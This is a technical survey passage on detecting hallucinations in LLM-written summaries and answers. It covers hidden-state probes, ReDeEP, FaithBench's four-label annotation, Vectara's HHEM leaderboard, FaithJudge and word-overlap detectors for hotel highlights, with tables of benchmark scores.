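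The main probes were trained on answers from five models, including the one under test. On Llama-3.3-70B's own answers, a linear probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for surprise. A version that also adjusted the language model's weights reached 0.90 and caught about 70% of invented entities at a 10% false-positive rate. Surprise did much better on short trivia answers, at 0.81, so a probe's advantage may be larger on longer texts such as summaries. Probes trained only on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones, while those trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind on short ones.

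In a separate experiment, each probe was trained only on its own model's answers and then tested on answers from the other four models. Its ROC-AUC on the other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its ROC-AUC on its own model's answers. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own. All the errors were natural or elicited, so the results suggest that probes can work on another model's text when the errors come from ordinary generation.

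Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use an "observer" model to check responses written by other models. The observer reads the source and the finished response, and a linear probe predicts hallucination from the observer's hidden states, averaged over the response. They trained the probes on RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses, none written by the observers. The probes worked best near the middle layers, and leaving one of the six response-writing models out of training lowered ROC-AUC by at most about 0.02. Because the method needs only the observer's hidden states, it can be used on summaries by closed models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot see.

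Across RAGTruth's three tasks, the four observers' probes had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 to 0.89. Asking the same observers directly whether a response was unsupported gave only 0.42 to 0.73, though the team tried just one prompt. The probes did worst on summaries, at 0.77 to 0.84, but the best one still beat the 0.75 scored by LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on the same responses.

The team also tested these probes, trained only on natural errors, on the requested errors in HaluEval. ROC-AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.70 on summaries but was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering. Length may have helped on question answering, because wrong answers tend to be longer in both datasets. In RAGTruth's summaries, length alone was close to chance, at 0.52. Training on natural errors was therefore useful but imperfect for detecting requested errors in summaries. The experiment did not test whether probes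 trained on requested errors can detect natural ones.

### ReDeEP: attention to the source against stored knowledge

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built a detector from two more specific measurements. One concerns attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each selected head, ReDeEP finds the source tokens that receive the most attention and measures how similar their hidden states are to that of the word being written. The other measures how much selected later layers change the model's prediction of the next word by adding stored knowledge. In outline,

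hallucination score = α × stored knowledge added − β × use of the source

where α and β are positive weights, and the method sums over the selected layers and heads. The 1889 clause should score high on stored knowledge and low on use of the source. A wrong day copied from elsewhere in the source might not, because the model did use the source.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Llama models' own responses in RAGTruth, where its ROC-AUC was 0.75 for Llama-2-7B and 0.82 for the 13B model. Surprise scored 0.51 for the 7B model, about the same as guessing, which supports the idea that a model's natural errors need not be improbable under that model. But SAPLMA, an ordinary probe on hidden states, scored 0.70 and 0.80, so the more elaborate measurements improved on it by only about 0.05 and 0.02.

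Chen and colleagues ran ReDeEP on all 2,700 RAGTruth test responses, most of which were written by other models. They also ran it on TRIVIA+, which contains only question answering and no Llama output.

| Model that ReDeEP reads | ROC-AUC, own RAGTruth responses | ROC-AUC, all RAGTruth | F1, all RAGTruth | ROC-AUC, TRIVIA+ | F1, TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.630 | 0.593 | 0.535 |
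| Llama-2-13B | 0.798 | 0.727 | 0.612 | 0.600 | 0.531 |

The 7B version scored one point lower on all the models' responses than on its own, and the 13B version scored seven points lower. The true drops may be larger, because error rates differ widely between the models in RAGTruth, and Rathmayr and colleagues found that pooling the models' responses makes detection easier.

In both full test sets, about 35% of responses contain errors, so flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.52. ReDeEP barely improved on that on TRIVIA+, partly because its memory use limits the length of text it can process. The method stores the attention between every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the memory it needs. On a graphics card with 95 gigabytes of memory, 14% of TRIVIA+ responses were too long for the 7B version and 22% were too long for the 13B version. Chen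 and colleagues gave these responses a default score of 0.5.

Those defaults probably do not explain the whole drop. If every comparison involving an unprocessed response is a coin flip, ReDeEP's ROC-AUC on the remaining comparisons would be about 0.63 for the 7B version and 0.66 for the 13B, still well below its scores on RAGTruth. Summaries of long documents would run into the same memory limit.

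## FaithBench: how detectors do on summaries written by LLMs

Small open models from 2023 wrote most of the unfaithful summaries in RAGTruth. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of models, with ten LLMs from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. Each model summarised the same 75 passages, and 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the 750 summaries. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%, partly because the team chose summaries on which detectors disagreed.

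### Four labels instead of two

The passages and summaries come from a public leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection software. Half the passages have fewer than 184 words, and many come from news or fact-checking datasets. Some passages were designed to confuse a model, so part of the data is elicited rather than natural. In one passage, "Hourglass" is both a song by the duo Disclosure and an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song appears on Taylor's album.

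Annotators marked every suspicious span in a summary, labeled it and usually noted why. The examples in the table come from their instructions.

| Label | Meaning | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | Readers may disagree about whether it is an error | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The train was almost 3 hours late. |
| Benign | Unsupported by the source, but true or reasonable | President Biden visited Japan. | Joe Biden was in Japan. |
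| Unwanted, intrinsic | Contradicts the source | I ate the pizza. | I tossed away the pizza. |
| Unwanted, extrinsic | Unsupported by the source or by general knowledge | I ordered a pizza. | The pizza is yummy. |

FaithBench labels a summary "consistent" if it has no marked spans, and otherwise gives it the most severe label among its spans. It would label the 1889 clause in the Eiffel Tower example benign, whereas most benchmarks would count it as an ordinary extrinsic error.

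The annotators' agreement score was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.68 when benign was added as a third class, and to 0.58 when the third class was questionable instead and benign summaries counted as consistent. These scores were measured after the annotators discussed their disagreements. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, so even specialists working alone overlook errors or judge them differently.

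### Disagreement over what counts as an error

The definition of an error affects which LLM looks most faithful. When Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place, with errors in 48% of its summaries. When they counted all three kinds, it fell to seventh, with a rate of 83%, because it made many benign additions. GPT-4o ranked first on unwanted errors but second to GPT-3.5-Turbo when all three kinds counted. Its four-point lead on unwanted errors was a difference of only three summaries, since there were 75 per model.

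Detectors also follow different rules. In their study of sentence verdicts, Zhang and colleagues told LLM judges to reject unsupported inferences and to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. A judge with that prompt might well flag one of FaithBench's benign examples, which infers from enrolment figures that the University of Mississippi has a diverse student body. FaithBench would score this as a false alarm because it groups benign summaries with consistent ones when testing detectors. It groups questionable summaries with unwanted ones.

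Other projects have tried to separate ambiguous cases from clear ones. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists looked for ambiguities that would make sentences in meeting summaries hard to judge, and two experts made the final decisions. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was about 0.73, so people can recognise such cases fairly consistently. Plain annotation mistakes are also common. A reviewer corrected dozens of them in the dataset for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), according to the paper's acknowledgements.

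*Verifying the Verifiers* rechecked 1,749 items from fact-checking benchmarks, not all of them summaries, and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Correcting the mislabelled items and removing the ambiguous ones raised Llama-3.3-70B's macro-F1 from 67 to 78. This gain may be inflated. The same model's macro-F1 on the ambiguous items was only 8, far worse than guessing, which suggests that the team searched for doubtful labels partly among those LLMs disagreed with.

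### Scores close to guessing

The table gives the main detectors' results in per cent. HHEM is Vectara's own detector, and True-NLI is an entailment model from Google. RAGAS and TruLens use an LLM to check a summary's claims one by one.

| Type | Detector | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained partly on synthetic data | MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| | MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 52.0 | 51.2 |
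| | MiniCheck, Flan-T5 version | 50.1 | 49.2 |
| Trained partly on natural errors | TrueTeacher | 52.9 | 37.6 |
| | HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Trained on entailment and other existing data | AlignScore, large version | 52.0 | 36.8 |
| | True-NLI | 51.0 | 28.5 |
| | HHEM-1 | 48.7 | 42.4 |
| LLM judge with a simple prompt | o1-mini | 61.2 | 48.2 |
| | o3-mini | 58.9 | 44.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 56.2 | 39.9 |
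| LLM judge with claim splitting | RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.3 | 57.1 |
| | TruLens with GPT-4o | 61.1 | 51.9 |

Neither synthetic nor natural training data gave a clear advantage, since every trained detector scored within about five points of guessing. The detectors made different kinds of errors. Given that about 67% of the summaries count as unfaithful, HHEM-2.1-Open's two scores imply that it caught only about 9% of them. GPT-4o caught about 16% and passed about 96% of the faithful summaries. The DeBERTa version of MiniCheck caught roughly 70% of the unfaithful summaries but also flagged about 60% of the faithful ones.

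The results changed when Bao and colleagues scored individual sentences. MiniCheck, which was trained on single sentences, did best, and its DeBERTa version scored 58.4%. RAGAS fell to 50.0%, so even when it correctly rejected a summary, it may often have missed the sentence with the error.

### The effect of choosing disputed summaries

To spare annotators the obvious cases, Bao and colleagues first ran five detectors on the leaderboard's summaries: True-NLI, TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and two LLM judges, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed unsuitable passages.

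This selection almost guarantees low scores for those five detectors. If they split three to two on a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%. Other detectors also score lower if the same summaries are difficult for them. FaithBench probably contains few errors that all five detectors missed, because those would not have counted as disagreements, so it is not simply a collection of the hardest errors.

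Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on FaithBench and on three datasets without this filtering. For FaithBench, they used each summary's majority label and left out the benign and questionable cases. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for whole summaries. The first column of scores covers summaries by fine-tuned T5, BART and PEGASUS models, and the other three cover LLM summaries.

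| Detector | Fine-tuned summarisers | RAGTruth news | Council meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large version | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
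| o3-mini as judge | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

GPT-4o and the larger MiniCheck did about as well on RAGTruth's LLM summaries as on summaries by fine-tuned models, but much worse on FaithBench. So their low FaithBench scores don't mean that they fail on LLM summaries in general. The way FaithBench's summaries were selected probably explains much of the drop, although its inclusion of newer summarisers may also contribute.

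The smaller detectors and TrueTeacher had already scored lower on the unfiltered LLM summaries than on summaries by older models. Tang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an earlier generation, when much of what was then recent progress in detection was on summaries by models that predated the Transformer. TrueTeacher was trained on natural errors made by T5 models. It scored 78% on summaries by T5 and similar models but 57% to 62% on the unfiltered LLM summaries, so natural training errors can become outdated as well as synthetic ones.

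Some of the loss comes from judging a whole summary at once. When Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into claims, all seven trained detectors improved on FaithBench, with HHEM-2.1-Open rising from 53% to 67%. But on RAGTruth, splitting lowered the larger MiniCheck's score from 79% to 73%.

Studies also disagreed about which prompt worked better. Bao and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt from Google's FACTS benchmark did worse than a simple one with all four OpenAI models they tried, and suspected that the reasoning led the models into errors. Tamber and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o and o3-mini, using a modified FACTS prompt and excluding the debatable summaries.

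### Vectara's leaderboard

The leaderboard that supplied FaithBench's material ranks LLMs by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Vectara gives each LLM the same articles and the same prompt, then runs HHEM on the output. HHEM takes an article and its summary and returns a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published figure is

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles the LLM summarised

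An LLM that refuses difficult articles could lower its rate, so the leaderboard also reports the share of articles that each LLM summarised.

Vectara has changed its HHEM detector several times. An early model card, *Hallucination evaluation model*, describes training on entailment data and then on three datasets that include FEVER. Vectara also trained HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth's natural errors, but keeps the full details confidential. A new version can reverse an earlier verdict, as in an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* where a summary names a film's director and writer, whom the source doesn't mention. The first HHEM gave the summary 0.98, and HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26.

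The original leaderboard used about 1,000 mostly short articles, and the best LLMs eventually had similar scores near the top. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with 7,731 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a manual on how a processor starts up. The new prompt tells the LLM to use only the passage, draw no inferences and keep the summary to at most 20% of the original length.

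Hallucination rates rose on the new articles and were generally higher for long or complex ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. The then newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The developers have since released newer models. Rates from the old and new leaderboards are not comparable because the articles and the prompt both changed.

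Some of the most capable models did worse than a small, cheap one. One possible reason is that they add more inferences and background knowledge, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in FaithBench. The leaderboard's prompt forbids such additions, so it is fair to count them as hallucinations, but a single rate doesn't show how many of them would mislead a reader.

### How detector errors change the gaps between models

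An LLM's measured rate depends on the detector as well as on the LLM. If h is the true share of unfaithful summaries, r is the detector's recall and s is the share of faithful summaries that it passes, then

measured rate = r × h + (1 − s) × (1 − h)

If r and s are the same for two LLMs, the gap between their measured rates is

measured gap = (r + s − 1) × true gap = (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) × true gap

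A detector with a balanced accuracy of 80% would shrink a true ten-point gap between two LLMs to six points, and one at 62% would shrink it to 2.4. The LLMs would stay in the same order, apart from chance variation.

Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* reports tests of HHEM-2.3, the commercial version behind the leaderboard at the time. On summaries of shorter council meetings, it had a recall of 59% and a balanced accuracy of 78%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of faithful text. On longer ones, it had a recall of 73% and a balanced accuracy of 86%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1%. If its error rates were the same on the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's measured hallucination rate of 3.3% would correspond to a true rate of 1% to 3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% to a true rate of 17% to 19%. The true gap between the two models would be larger than the leaderboard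 shows. This is only an illustration, because HHEM may perform differently on the leaderboard's articles.

The order can change if the detector catches one LLM's errors more easily than another's. Suppose two LLMs each hallucinate in 10% of summaries, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. If it catches 80% of the first LLM's errors and 50% of the second's, it reports rates of 12.5% and 9.5%. The second LLM looks better only because the detector misses more of its errors. A larger dataset does not fix this. With 7,731 articles, chance would move a 10% rate by less than one point, so the three-point gap would wrongly look like a real difference.

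FaithBench's human labels offer a partial check on the HHEM leaderboard's ranking of LLMs. Tamber and colleagues compared the leaderboard with the labels for all error types and found that 16 of the 45 pairs among the ten LLMs were in the opposite order. In the rankings that Bao and colleagues published, only five pairs differ. The two teams combined the annotators' labels differently and may have used different versions of the leaderboard. The LLMs' rates on FaithBench also come from disputed summaries, so even the human ranking might not hold on ordinary ones.

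### FaithJudge: showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues also developed FaithJudge, an LLM judge whose prompt includes human-labelled summaries of the same article. For each FaithBench summary, these are the nine summaries by the other LLMs, with the annotators' marked spans, labels and related source passages. The table compares FaithJudge with the FACTS prompt, which contains no labelled examples. Scores are balanced accuracy in per cent on FaithBench's consistent and unwanted summaries.

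| Judge | Without labelled summaries | With nine labelled summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |

The three stronger judges improved by 11 to 15 points, while the smallest did not improve. More examples mainly helped the judge catch more errors, but also slightly increased false alarms. A majority vote among several judges did no better than o3-mini alone.

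The 84% figure excludes the debatable cases. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. If benign summaries count as faithful and questionable ones as unfaithful, as in the original FaithBench test, the same verdicts give a balanced accuracy of about 78%.

FaithJudge suits a leaderboard, where many LLMs summarise the same articles and people need to label each article's summaries only once. It doesn't work for a user's new document, because nobody has labelled other summaries of it. The labelled examples may also help by showing mistakes that several LLMs make with the same article, which general examples can't do. Still, a few general examples improved GPT-4o's results in *Verifying the Verifiers*.

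The method also raised balanced accuracy on the other tasks in RAGTruth, from 82% to 85% for question answering and from 75% to 85% for business descriptions. FaithJudge's leaderboard combines these tasks with summaries and counts invalid responses as hallucinations. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates are not comparable with those from HHEM because the tasks and rules differ.

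Tamber and colleagues checked whether judges favoured their own output. As judges, o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both found the fewest hallucinations in Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses. Gemini ranked o3-mini's responses first and its own second, so it showed no obvious favouritism.

### Word overlap and LLM judges on hotel summaries

FaithBench's passages resemble the news and encyclopaedia text that many detectors were trained on. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) instead tested detectors on "hotel highlights", short LLM-written texts that the travel company trivago uses to present a hotel's best features. In one hallucinated example, a highlight described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

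Between 19 and 22 annotators judged each of 120 highlights, and the team compared each detector's score with the share of annotators who found a hallucination. This preserves the annotators' disagreement instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no label.

| Method | Rank correlation with annotators |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Share of words that also occur in the hotel description | 0.63 |
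| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU, overlap of word sequences | 0.51 |
| LaBSE, similarity of text embeddings | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

Plain word overlap did better than most of the trained methods. Its correlation is too close to the newer entailment model's to tell from 120 highlights which is better. Highlights are short, and an invented feature such as the Hudson River adds words that the description lacks, so overlap can catch it. Overlap would be much less useful for the Wednesday summary, because all of that summary's words occur in the source.

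LLM judges had the harder task of marking the exact errors in 496 highlights. Crowd workers found no error in 58% of them. GPT-4o found no error in only 21, and its reasons were often nonsensical. o3-mini found no error in 492, though the few errors it marked were real. It had been the best judge in FaithJudge, where it had nine labelled summaries to guide it. Here, Schmidtová and colleagues showed the judges a correct highlight and told them to be more lenient, but this did not help, and the judges marked more errors.

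The team tested word overlap and the LLM judges against different labels, so these results do not prove that word overlap is the better detector. The labels used to test the judges were poor. The team spent almost £800 on crowd workers, but only 24% of them passed the attention checks, which o3-mini and Gemma 3 both passed. trivago's experts then reviewed 60 of the errors the workers had marked and found that 32 were not errors. They expected only two of the other 28 to lead to compensation claims or serious damage to the company's reputation.
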